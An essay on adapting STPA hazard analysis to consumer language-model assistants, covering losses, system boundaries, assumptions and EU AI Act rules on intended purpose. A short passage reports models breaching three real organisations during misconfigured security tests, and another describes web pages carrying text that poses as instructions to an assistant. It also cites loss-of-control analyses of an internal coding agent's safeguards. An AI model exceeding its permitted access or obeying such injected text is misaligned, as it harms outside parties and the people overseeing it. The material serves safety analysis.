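# Defining Losses, Hazards and Boundaries for General-Purpose Language-Model Deployments

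## What the first step produces, and why open-ended assistants make it hard

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause an accident, so that its designers can prevent it. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it with John Thomas, and their *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains it for practitioners. According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use it widely. Specialists from NASA and several aviation authorities have also tried it on real systems, in a review sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

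Its use on AI is much more recent. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found only a handful of applications to AI systems. The method was developed around aircraft and power plants, and it is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, meaning a product built on a language model and not offered for any single task, such as a consumer chatbot. The difficulty begins with the first step, in which the analysts decide which outcomes are unacceptable, where the system ends, and which of its states must never occur.

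### Safety as a control problem

In most older hazard analysis techniques, the analyst divides the system into parts, works out how each part could fail, and traces how one failure leads to the next. This works well for valves and relays but poorly for software, which seldom wears out or stops at random. Software usually causes harm by carrying out instructions that are dangerous in the situation at hand.

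*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the gap with the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft was meant to shut off its descent engines when sensors in its legs detected contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the vibration produced a brief contact signal. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up, and the fall destroyed the craft. The sensors and the software had both behaved within specification, so a search for a broken part would have found none.

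Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, a working picture of the process's current state, which in software may be just a few stored variables. Losses occur when the controllers together fail to keep the system within certain limits, whether because a part broke, feedback arrived late, or the process model was wrong, as it was in the lander. This approach is appealing for language models because an assistant can give a fluent, false answer about a medicine without containing anything an engineer would call a fault.

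STPA turns this view into four steps.

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis: the losses, the system boundary, the system-level hazards and the system-level constraints.
2. They draw a control structure, a model of who or what controls what and of the feedback that comes back.
3. They go through each control action and find the contexts in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it, or ending it too early or too late would lead to a hazard.
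4. They construct loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take such an unsafe action, or why a sound command might not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas remark that the second and third steps run the same way whether the subject is safety, security or privacy, so anything that distinguishes a privacy analysis from an analysis of physical injury has to enter in the first step. The third step defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard on the list from the first step. If that list is poor, so is the definition of "unsafe" used in the rest of the analysis.

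As they work, the analysts also link each scenario to an unsafe control action, each unsafe control action to a hazard, and each hazard to one or more losses. This traceability lets a team rank a long list of findings by the losses they could lead to, and lets a reviewer see why any requirement exists.

### The terms, in a nuclear plant

Leveson and Thomas explain their vocabulary with a nuclear power plant beside a city.

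A *loss* is an outcome that involves something of value to stakeholders, the people and organizations with something at stake, and that they find unacceptable. Analysts usually list the stakeholders, ask what each values, and define a loss for each value. For example, the people of the city value their lives, so one loss is death or injury. The operator values the electricity, so another is the loss of power generation.

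The *system boundary* separates what the analysis treats as the system from everything else, which is called the *environment*. The analyst chooses where to draw it, and Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing it around the parts over which the designers have some control. The reactor is therefore inside the boundary, while the wind and the city's location are in the environment, although both affect whether anybody dies.

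A *system-level hazard* is a state of the system, or a set of conditions in it, from which a loss will follow if the environment is at its worst. Here it is the release of radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas write it as "Nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials", with references in brackets to the losses it can cause: loss of life or injury, loss of the plant's mission, environmental loss and loss of power generation. (They have further tests for a well-written hazard, among them that it names no single component.)

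A *system-level constraint* is mostly the hazard restated as a prohibition. For example, the plant must not release dangerous materials. A constraint can also cover what must happen if prevention fails. If the plant does release dangerous materials, someone must detect the release and act to limit the loss. Both constraints leave out solutions such as a containment building or an alarm, because a team that names a solution this early may overlook a better one.

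Leveson and Thomas separate hazards, such as a radiation leak, from losses, such as deaths from that leak, because designers have more control over hazards. An engineer can be held to a promise about the leak, but can't promise that nobody in the city will die, since that depends partly on the wind. Preventing losses is the reason for the work, and the hazard is the last point at which designers can act to prevent them.

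Under this definition, a release is still a hazard on a day when the wind blows out to sea and nobody is harmed, so the analysis also covers releases that harm nobody. The team does not need to settle how likely an onshore wind is before starting the analysis, because the definition already assumes one.

Rismani and colleagues, adapting the method to AI, define a hazard more loosely, as a state or condition that could be a potential source of harm. The difference is slight for an industrial plant, but almost any paragraph an assistant writes could be a source of harm to someone, so the looser wording would exclude very little. The stricter wording at least requires the analyst to name the circumstances in which the loss follows.

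### Where an open-ended assistant fits badly

Engineers often derive a machine's hazards from its purpose. Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components acting together toward a common goal, and their sample hazards include a satellite that cannot collect scientific data and a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission. Each of these hazards is a failure to achieve the system's purpose. The same method works for a language-model product with a single purpose. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a model to help with safety analysis. One hazard it lists is that the tool emails out a report while validation errors remain unresolved, which anyone who knows the tool's purpose can see is wrong.

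Nobody can say in that sense what a consumer assistant is for. People use it for help with tax forms, for eulogies and for company. A detailed account of how a poison acts is the right output for a crime novelist, but the same text would be the wrong output for somebody planning a murder. The analyst therefore cannot list "the assistant describes a poison" as a state that must never occur, but cannot treat it as always acceptable either.

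Rismani and colleagues had a similar problem when they analysed text-to-image platforms. A boundary drawn around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anybody inside it could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to making and publishing a video storyboard, where the prompt, the safety filter and the decision to publish are each under someone's control. Narrowing the boundary was sensible, but it covers only one use, and the company that runs a general assistant is responsible for the others as well.

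Another difficulty is that an assistant's words cause a loss only when somebody believes them, is hurt by them or acts on them. In the nuclear example, radiation injures people regardless of what they think. An assistant with tools can also delete a file or send a payment directly, and that part of the problem is closer to ordinary engineering. With words, the designers control only the start of the path from hazard to loss, and the rest depends on a stranger's beliefs, feelings and decisions.

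STPA has terms for mistaken beliefs, which is one reason to think it suits the subject. In Thomas's account, every controller forms beliefs that shape its decisions. Leveson explains the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant partly by such a belief. Operators and designers assumed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst in the reactor, so they thought a runaway reaction was impossible. The false belief is a cause, and the loss is the explosion and the harm to the two people it struck. Rismani and colleagues likewise place a user's wrong mental model among the causes identified in the fourth step. They observe that trained specialists operated older safety-critical software, whereas AI tools reach people with no accurate picture of what the tools can do. Their example is a physician who does not understand why an alarm has sounded and orders the wrong test.

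That placement seems right for the physician but less so for a user who comes away from weeks of conversation convinced that her family is plotting against her. She has already lost something before she acts on that belief, and an analysis that counts the belief only as a cause of some later event leaves out that loss. Feelings such as grief and attachment fit even less well, because a process model describes only what a controller takes to be true. Leveson and Thomas's eight sample losses range from loss of life to loss of power generation. The closest to the informational and psychological harms of a chatbot are loss of sensitive information and loss of customer satisfaction.

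The worst-case clause in the definition of a hazard is also hard to apply to an assistant. For the plant, the worst case is a wind that blows steadily toward the city, which a meteorologist can describe. If an assistant's readers are part of its environment, the worst case is a reader who will believe anything or misuse anything. Nearly every answer then leads to a loss, so the definition gives a designer no guidance. The analyst therefore has to say something about which readers the worst case includes, a choice the plant's engineers did not have to make about the wind.

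The remaining difficulty is disagreement about what counts as a loss. Peter Ladkin, discussing Leveson's definitions, notes that people stipulate the losses rather than deriving them from systems science. He adds that people typically agree to a considerable extent, on deaths, injuries, lost money and damage. Rismani and colleagues argue that this consensus is missing for AI, where harms are diverse, contested and dependent on context. The losses in their image-generation case include loss of creativity and loss of diversity, which reasonable people would weigh very differently and some would not count as losses at all.

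Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable. This breadth is harmless where people broadly agree, but it can admit conflicting losses where they do not. For example, a parent may regard explicit fiction as a harm to a teenager, while a novelist may regard the refusal to write it as a harm to her work. Rismani and colleagues describe a poorly designed safety filter as one that lets through too many harmful outputs or suppresses too much legitimate use. That is fair, but people like the parent and the novelist disagree about what counts as "harmful" and "legitimate". The method leaves that decision to the analysts, but lets them record it and see everything that depends on it.

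### What a missing loss costs

Leveson's earlier book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) shows why an incomplete list is a problem, using the example of the system that develops, approves and prescribes medicines in the United States. The example begins with two losses, which are that a drug treatment damages patients' health and that patients do not get the treatment they need. Three hazards follow: the public is exposed to an unsafe drug, people take drugs unsafely, and patients do not get an effective treatment they require.

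The analysts could easily have listed only the damage that drugs do, since that is what "drug safety" brings to mind. The hazard of patients going without effective treatment would then have matched no listed loss and been left out. The analysis would also have omitted the conditions listed under that hazard, such as medicines that people cannot afford, needless delays in development and physicians who do not prescribe what their patients need. It would also have omitted the requirements that approval should not be unnecessarily delayed and that patients should be able to obtain their drugs.

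The gap then affects the later steps. In the third step, the team examines the regulator's power to approve a drug. They record the approval of a dangerous drug because it leads to a hazard on the list, but they have no ground for recording the failure to approve a good one, which leads to no listed hazard. As a result, nobody looks in the fourth step for the reasons a good drug might not be approved, and the analysis would find little fault with a regulator that approved no new drugs.

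Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst who finds an important unsafe control action that matches no hazard should suspect that a hazard is missing and go back to add it. This fixes some analyses, since the steps are meant to be repeated, but it relies on someone noticing a problem that nothing in the hazard list would lead them to look for.

*Engineering a Safer World* explains that medicines are a harder case than most machines because withholding a drug can kill, while most machines are safe when they do nothing, like a missile that stays on its launcher. A general-purpose assistant is more like the drug, because refusing to answer can also do harm. A parent who asks at night which of a child's symptoms call for a hospital may be worse off with a refusal than with an imperfect answer. If the list of losses includes only harms from bad answers, an assistant that refuses every question satisfies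 every constraint the analysts can derive from that list.

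## Drawing the system boundary

A hazard is a state of the system, so the analyst has to decide where the system ends before defining a hazard. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, notes that a boundary need not follow any physical or technical separation and may mark only a division of responsibility.

The choice of boundary matters because a state outside it cannot be listed as a hazard. If the boundary encloses what the designers can control, as advised, the analyst can test a proposed hazard by asking whether someone inside can prevent it, or notice it and limit the damage. The answer is usually clear for a reactor, but for an assistant it depends on who counts as inside, and there are at least five defensible ways to decide that.

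### Five boundaries for one assistant

Suppose a parent asks a consumer assistant how much of a fever medicine to give a two-year-old, and the assistant replies with an adult dose.

The narrowest boundary encloses only the model, the trained network that turns one piece of text into another. Its developers choose the training data, the design and the tests, and they can state a hazard such as "the model gives an adult dose in answer to a question about a child", but nothing that depends on what happens to the text afterwards. If a filter catches the answer, the model's output is just as wrong, but nobody is at risk. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework states that software alone does not typically lead to losses, because it has to run in some context, which may determine which losses apply.

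Rismani and colleagues decided against drawing the boundary at the model because the people they consulted said they could see and control little of what a model learns. Developers choose the data and the architecture, but they have little control over the internal representations that result, so a hazard located in those representations would fail the control test. A boundary at the model may still suit a company that publishes a model for others to run and controls nothing downstream, but a company that runs an assistant controls much more.

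A wider boundary includes the whole product, meaning the model with its standing instructions, filters, tools and interface. A product team writes the instructions, sets the thresholds at which filters block text, and decides which tools the assistant may use without asking. The hazard becomes "the product gives dosing advice without establishing who the medicine is for", and the team can prevent that without retraining the model. This boundary also lets the analysis include hazards from tools, such as an unauthorised payment, and hazards from refusing, since a filter can block a sound answer. The parent is outside the boundary, so whether she notices that the dose looks high depends on the environment, and in the worst case she doesn't notice.

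Putting the user, a parent, inside the boundary makes her a controller again who chooses the question, judges the answer and gives the medicine. The analyst can then write a hazard that involves both parent and assistant, such as settling on a dose that neither has checked. Rismani and colleagues show why such hazards are useful with the case of a hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening illness, in premature babies. They point out that an audit of the warning model alone could report acceptable performance while a clinician who trusts the warnings too much still misdiagnoses an infant.

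The clinician, however, works for a hospital, which can train her and even require her to follow the tool. Nobody has that authority over a parent at home. With the parent inside the boundary, an analyst can satisfy the method by writing "the user must check the dose with a pharmacist", a constraint that nobody can enforce and that moves responsibility from the company to its customer. This boundary also leaves out the company's staff, so the analyst would have nowhere to record, for example, that forty parents complained last month and nobody read the complaints.

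A boundary drawn around the provider, the company that runs the assistant, includes the managers who set launch dates and budgets, the safety teams who set requirements, and the staff who can withdraw a faulty version. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets a boundary of this kind around a generic AI developer's organisation, and applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that the developer uses internally. One of its hazards is that safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. This hazard would be hard to define with a narrower boundary, because the safeguards include monitoring, code review and staff decisions about how much freedom the agent gets.

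Carlucci and colleagues place society outside the system boundary, as a higher-level stakeholder affected by what the developer releases. They treat the theft of a model as a loss of intellectual property for the developer, but assign loss of life and the uncontrolled spread of the technology to the societal level. They argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on.

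That may suit an agent that edits the company's own code, but it would be a mistake for a consumer assistant, where the child who receives the wrong dose is outside the company. The method does not require it either, because the boundary limits which hazards the analyst can write but not which losses. Leveson and Thomas explicitly allow losses that involve parts of the environment beyond the designer's control. In their reactor example, the nearby city is outside the plant, but deaths there still count as losses.

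The widest boundary includes the provider, the businesses that build products on its model, and the regulators over both. Leveson and Thomas count regulation, insurance and the courts among the means of controlling safety. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software containing machine learning, counts training, human oversight and government regulation as controllers. Only this boundary lets an analyst define hazards that depend on both the provider and another business. For example, the provider may correct the dosing error in its own assistant while a pharmacy's app keeps running the old version, or each company may assume that the other checks the patient's age.

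But a boundary wide enough to include a government makes the control test too easy to pass, because someone inside it can act on almost anything. A team at the provider cannot give orders to a regulator, so it would address many of its findings to people who never asked for them. The test works better if it also requires that whoever can act will receive the analysis and answer for the result.

By that standard, the provider's organisation is the best default boundary for a company analysing its own assistant. It contains everyone who can change the product and excludes the parent, whose judgement the company cannot guarantee. Hazards that fall between organisations then need a second, coarser analysis that the parties do together.

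### Hard cases for the control test

Some things, such as the user, are still hard to place when the boundary is drawn around the provider. Her beliefs belong to the environment because the provider cannot decide what they are, but it can decide what the product does with what she tells it. If a parent has written that her child is two, that statement is inside the system, and "the product gives an adult dose after the user has said that the patient is a small child" passes the test.

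The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework recommends accounting for external factors by examining how the system detects and responds to them. The same approach works for a user who shows signs of distress in a long conversation. The provider can't control the user's distress, but it can influence whether the product ignores those signs.

A business that builds on the provider's interface is harder to place inside or outside the boundary, because it controls things that the provider does not. Suppose a pharmacy chain writes its own instructions for the model and offers the result to customers as a medicines adviser. The pharmacy can change those instructions, but only the provider can retrain the model. The provider can also set terms of use and cut off access, but it may never see how the pharmacy presents an answer. "The adviser gives doses without asking the patient's age" is therefore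 a hazard for the pharmacy's analysis. The provider's analysis can include a different hazard, in which the provider keeps serving an app after learning that it gives wrong doses.

Each company then has to make assumptions about the other, and how much it assumes matters. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, analyses a driverless vehicle that carries goods around an industrial site. It assumes that the vehicle's sensors, motion control and stop functions work correctly and meet their safety requirements, so the analyst can concentrate on the traffic around the vehicle. This is reasonable for parts that have their own safety requirements, but a pharmacy that assumed the same of a language model would leave the main hazard out of its analysis.

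Third-party tools raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the assistant can make payments through another company's service, the provider cannot repair that company's software, but the provider does choose whether to connect the service, what permissions to request and when to disconnect it. The system therefore includes the connection but not the service itself, which is part of the environment. "The assistant can move money without the account holder's agreement" passes the control test, but a fault in the payment service does not.

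A web page is outside the system until the assistant fetches it, at which point a copy is inside. Many assistants search the web and read what they find, and anyone can write a page that contains a false dose, or even text that poses as an instruction to the assistant. The provider can't control the original page, but it can decide which sources the assistant may draw on and whether text from a page can ever count as a command. For designers, a hostile page is a more definite worst case to prepare for than a gullible reader, much like the wind at the reactor.

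The last group is people who never use the product. An assistant may tell a user that his neighbour has a criminal record when she has none. She has no account, has agreed to no terms and may never learn why people avoid her. She is in the environment, as the residents of the city were, and what happens to her still counts as a loss. The provider can act on two states here: the product makes unsupported, damaging claims about a named person, and the provider has no way to receive complaints from people who aren't customers. An analyst who extended the boundary only to include the user could easily miss the second state.

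Some states will fail the test wherever the boundary is drawn. If the parent copies the wrong dose into an online forum, the provider cannot take it back. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework advises analysts to document such hazards anyway, because someone else may need to manage the risk and it may still be possible to reduce the loss. Documenting them also prevents later readers from mistaking an omission for a finding that there is no danger.

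### How the PHASE study drew its boundaries

Rismani and colleagues describe how they set boundaries for real AI systems in three case studies, which they used to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One case is a Dutch sepsis tool that uses linear regression, a simple statistical model. Another is a Canadian system that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. The third covers filmmakers' use of demonstration platforms that turn written prompts into images for storyboards. The team wanted different kinds of AI and needed access to people who knew how each system was developed.

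The lead author gathered information differently for each system. For the sepsis tool, she held a preliminary meeting with the development side and relied mainly on a published paper about the project. For the insulin system, she met two reinforcement-learning researchers, monthly for eight months according to the main text and more often according to the supplement. For the image generators, she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, involving both people who develop such models and artists who use them. She then followed the steps of STPA, spending 10 to 12 hours on each part of the image case, and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

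Each system ended up with three boundaries, and each boundary had its own hazards.

| System | Boundary | One of its hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Collecting and processing data | The training data carry wrong labels |
| | Developing and evaluating the model | Nobody can interpret the model's output |
| | Clinical use | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
| Insulin dosing | Designing the learning model | The model gives too large a dose in simulation |
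| | Running it in the artificial pancreas | The patient receives too large a dose |
| | Patient care | The physician cannot monitor the patient |
| Image generator | Preparing training data | The dataset contains harmful content |
| | Building the model into a public demo | The demo generates an unsafe image |
| | Making a video with the demo | The video spreads false and harmful information |

The boundaries follow the work of building and using a system, and the authors placed them where the people involved said they could make decisions. Three boundaries happened to fit each system, but the guideline doesn't set a number. According to its supplement, analysts should consider what the designers control, how much information the analyst has, and any goal that regulation or policy imposes.

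The advice to draw the boundary around the parts with the most available information is practical but risky. The three parts of the image case were chosen because they had the most public information. An outside analyst has little alternative, but a provider that did the same would leave out the parts of its own organisation that it understood least, which most need study.

In the insulin case, control passes from people to the algorithm during operation, and the algorithm adjusts the dose by itself. Analysts could draw a boundary around that operation and reason directly about overdoses and underdoses. A boundary around operation was less useful for the image generators, because people said they had limited ability to interpret or directly control the model while it was producing an image. The useful boundaries were around the earlier work of preparing data and building the product, and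 around later decisions about what to do with the images. An assistant resembles the insulin system when it sends a payment and the image generator when it writes an answer for somebody to read.

In the image case, the downstream boundary replaced a vaguer one, "use of the demo". In the example from the paper's supplement, a filmmaker uses the demo to sketch ideas for a client, and the public eventually watches the video. A system with that purpose has recognisable hazards, such as a video that fails to meet the client's requirements. "Use of the demo" covers a birthday card and a forged news photograph equally well, so it gives an analyst no such purpose to work from. The provider of a general assistant cannot draw a boundary this specific for every use, but it can describe and limit the uses it permits.

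Using several boundaries also risks a return to analysing parts separately, the practice STPA began as a reaction against. Leveson and Thomas say that separate analysis works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, no feedback loops connect them, and the analyst can examine their interactions in pairs. An assistant meets none of these conditions. Users reword requests that a filter has blocked, staff adjust the filter in response, and the conversations that follow may end up in the next model's training data. Three separate analyses could each miss this feedback loop.

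Rismani and colleagues reply that interactions remain visible when the work is divided, because shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, and a hazard in one boundary can lead to losses defined in another. Their own material only partly supports this. The same six losses apply throughout the image case, and the same two teams appear in the control diagrams for preparing data and for building the demo. But they analysed each boundary separately, and the diagram for making the video includes the client, the filmmaker, the viewer, the demo and the video, but not the teams that set the filters. If a filter keeps blocking a filmmaker's harmless prompts, that diagram shows no link between the filmmaker and anyone who could adjust it.

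A team that divides an assistant in this way still has to draw the connections between the parts. It could begin with one coarse diagram of the whole, or enter every signal that crosses a boundary in the analyses on both sides. Berger likewise warns that isolating one use from the wider operation can take it out of context and invalidate the analysis. She accepts that analysts will sometimes omit outside influences to keep the work manageable, as long as they do so deliberately and with advice from people who know the system.

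### Writing down what the analysis assumes

The analysis accounts for things outside the boundary only through assumptions about how they behave. The definition of a hazard depends on these assumptions, because the analyst decides how bad the worst-case environment can be. If nobody writes an assumption down, readers can easily mistake it for a fact.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the coast of Washington state, where car ferries connect the islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Such movement is a fair sign of theft on land, but every car parked on a ferry moves with its engine off. The devices disabled the rental cars on board, and ferry service stopped until tow trucks had pulled them ashore. The devices had worked as intended, but their designers had assumed that the surface under a parked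 car would not move.

Berger gives a similar example of an autonomous vehicle that travels at 30 km/h in an area closed to people. The designers consider the speed safe because nobody is there to be hit, but they overlook the weather. When bad weather makes the road slippery, the vehicle needs longer to brake, and an accident can follow even if every part works.

The assumption that a test is isolated from the outside world also failed in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. An analysis that assumed isolation would have had no reason to list outsiders among the people a test could harm.

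Other assumptions start out true and become false. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag chat messages about bomb plots. When the plotters adopt new coded language, the agent's performance can decline while its human overseers still rely on the old assumptions. The same problem arises with a consumer assistant whenever its users find a new purpose for it, even if the provider changes nothing.

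Carlucci and colleagues provide an example of a written set of assumptions. They list the safeguards they assume a developer has, including logs of what its agents do, human review of code and channels for staff to report concerns. They give their sources and acknowledge that some items are modelling assumptions rather than reported practice. They assume that at least some agents run under technical restrictions, but not that these restrictions are comprehensive. Where their analysis relies on a safeguard that outsiders cannot verify, they treat the missing information as something the developer should disclose.

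Berger is stricter about safeguards. She describes STPA as a worst-case method, so analysts of an existing system do not count on protections that might fail when needed. The two positions are compatible if the analyst assumes only that a safeguard exists and still considers what happens when it fails.

For a consumer assistant, the provider might assume that account holders are adults, or that businesses will tell it when they use the model for something new. It should write each assumption as a plain sentence that could prove false, and list beside it the hazards that depend on it and the name of the person who will check it. If a school then gives accounts to its pupils, the provider will know which hazards to reassess.

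Two teams may still disagree about the boundary even if both keep such a record. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same sources to arrive at different control structures and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make such judgements auditable but don't eliminate them. With the record, a reviewer who disagrees with the boundary can challenge the specific assumption behind it.

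## Describing use that has no fixed purpose

Most of the assumptions in such a record are about who will talk to the assistant, what they will talk about, and what they will do with the answers. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose that would settle these questions, so the analyst has to describe its use from other evidence.

### How engineers normally bound use

Product safety law starts from a product's *intended purpose*, the use the supplier has in mind and tells buyers about. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate this with geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams, so the purpose determines what the manufacturer has to test for.

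Suppliers also have to think about *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, use they did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives writers of safety standards a common vocabulary, defines the term in much this way, as does the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

Engineers of self-driving cars add a third idea, the *operational design domain*, a written description of the conditions under which a system is designed to behave properly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that confidence in a system is easier to justify if the system only has to work in limited circumstances. For example, driving on a motorway is easier than driving on city streets, so a company might vouch for its car only on motorways and require the automation to disengage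 elsewhere. The car then needs a dependable way to detect which kind of road it is on.

All three work less well for a product that people can use for anything. Boine and Rolnick examined intended purpose in the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. The draft required providers of "high-risk" systems to reduce foreseeable risks through design, to reach a level of accuracy suited to the purpose, and to train on data that represented the people concerned. These duties assume that the provider knows the purpose before building the system. The provider of a general model would need different methods and data for each application from the outset. This defeats the point of a general model, and there are too many applications to cover them all. A city that later uses the model to decide on benefits knows the purpose, but it probably lacks the training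 data and expertise to comply.

The provider may not know what its model can do. Boine and Rolnick note that GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, probably because its training text happened to describe games. They also cite researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Unknown capabilities are a serious problem for a law that sets duties before training, but less serious for a hazard analysis, because the analyst can add a use when somebody discovers it.

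Foreseeable misuse has a different weakness. Misuse is use outside the intended purpose, so if a company offers its assistant for everything, only the uses it forbids count as misuse. An analyst who looks only for misuse would therefore miss the many predictable mistakes that happen in permitted use. For example, Boine and Rolnick mention lawyers who filed briefs containing court cases that GPT-4 had invented. Drafting a brief is an ordinary use of an assistant, and failing to check the citations is an ordinary mistake.

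An operational design domain is hard to apply to an assistant, which mostly has only the text the user types, whereas a car can sense the road. A crime novelist and a would-be poisoner may type the same question. The user's age, state of mind and plans for the answer affect whether it is dangerous, but the provider learns about them only if the user mentions them or the provider finds another way to ask.

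### Khlaaf's operational design domains for AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, nevertheless proposes extending the idea from cars to AI in general. She argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general model without a defined domain, because the number of applications, and therefore of risks, is too large. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. In her view, starting by evaluating a general model for every conceivable task would likewise go against established safety practice.

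She also warns against treating a system's purpose as a guarantee of safety. Engineers distinguish requirements, which define what a system should do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause while doing it. Even a complete list of intended uses could therefore include unsafe ones.

Khlaaf describes a domain under five headings:

- the application, with 17 examples ranging from human health to political advocacy
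- the people involved, including those whom the data or the output concern as well as the users
- the "vector", or the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- the organisation's assets, such as data, money and computing power

The assessors choose an application, go through the headings and their subheadings, and consider what hazards could arise from combinations of them. They record each hazard in an entry with a field for every heading. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent part of the population. The triggering event is its use on a patient with non-white skin, the characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The assessors rate each hazard by severity and frequency, choose measures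 to reduce the risk, and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the frequencies.

The headings are also useful for an assistant. For the parent's question about a fever medicine, they prompt the analyst to distinguish the person typing from the person taking the medicine, and then to ask whose age the product has established.

But a car's operational design domain excludes some conditions, whereas Khlaaf's headings mainly list things to consider. They become a boundary on use only when someone writes limits into them. Khlaaf also requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This suits a hospital that buys a model for one task, but the provider of a consumer assistant would have to keep assessing new uses indefinitely or stop offering some of them. A single conversation can also fall under several headings. A user may begin with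 a tax form, mention that she is filing alone because of a divorce, and end by saying she cannot see a reason to go on.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a variant for vehicles, "micro" operational design domains, that may fit conversation better. Each domain covers a narrow circumstance, such as driving in traffic, and has its own safety mechanism. A detector identifies which circumstance the car is in. A provider could similarly write one domain for questions about children's medicines, in which the assistant must know the child's age and weight before it discusses a dose, and another for conversations in which the user mentions suicide. These domains limit what the product does in recognisable situations, so the provider does not have to list every subject in advance.

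The arrangement then depends on recognising the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that somebody must show the detector is reliable, and they think this may be fairly simple for driving. It is harder in conversation, where "How much of this is too much?" could come from a careful parent or from someone considering an overdose, and the right reply differs. The analyst should therefore record what the product does when it cannot identify the situation.

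### What EU law now asks of a provider

In drafting the AI Act, EU lawmakers made several attempts to deal with systems with no fixed purpose. Boine and Rolnick recount that in November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, proposed to treat general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose and therefore no obligations under the Act. In May 2022 it instead proposed applying most high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, unless the provider had explicitly excluded those uses. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could simply write the exclusion into their terms of use.

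The law that emerged regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities and AI systems according to the risks they pose, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. The rules for models therefore do not depend on purpose, but purpose still matters for any product built on a model, including a consumer assistant.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would not let providers avoid high-risk classification as easily as Boine and Rolnick predicted. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including high-risk uses, especially where these are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude such uses if the provider's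 examples or product positioning promote them. The provider has to state any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

This position could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final guidelines will not be binding. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that sixteen arbitral institutions warned that the draft could impose duties on the wrong actors. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

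The draft supports the principle that, in a hazard analysis, what a product can do and how its provider presents it matter more than a disclaimer. It does not supply the description of use that the analysis needs. The listed areas, which include employment, education, credit and migration, determine which legal duties apply. A widower's nightly conversations with an assistant about his wife fall outside all of them, but the analyst still has to consider how those conversations could affect him.

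### Four ways to find out how people use an assistant

An analyst can begin with the provider's own words, using the Commission's list of relevant material as a checklist: instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation. Comparing these takes a few days at most and often reveals contradictions. If an advertisement shows a student preparing for an exam while the terms restrict the product to adults, someone in the company wants a use that someone else has assumed won't happen. This method misses uses that the provider has not thought of or would prefer not to advertise.

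The second method is to sample real conversations, and providers have published several large studies that do this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming et al., 2025), by a team from OpenAI and academia, used automated classifiers to label messages from more than a million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year.

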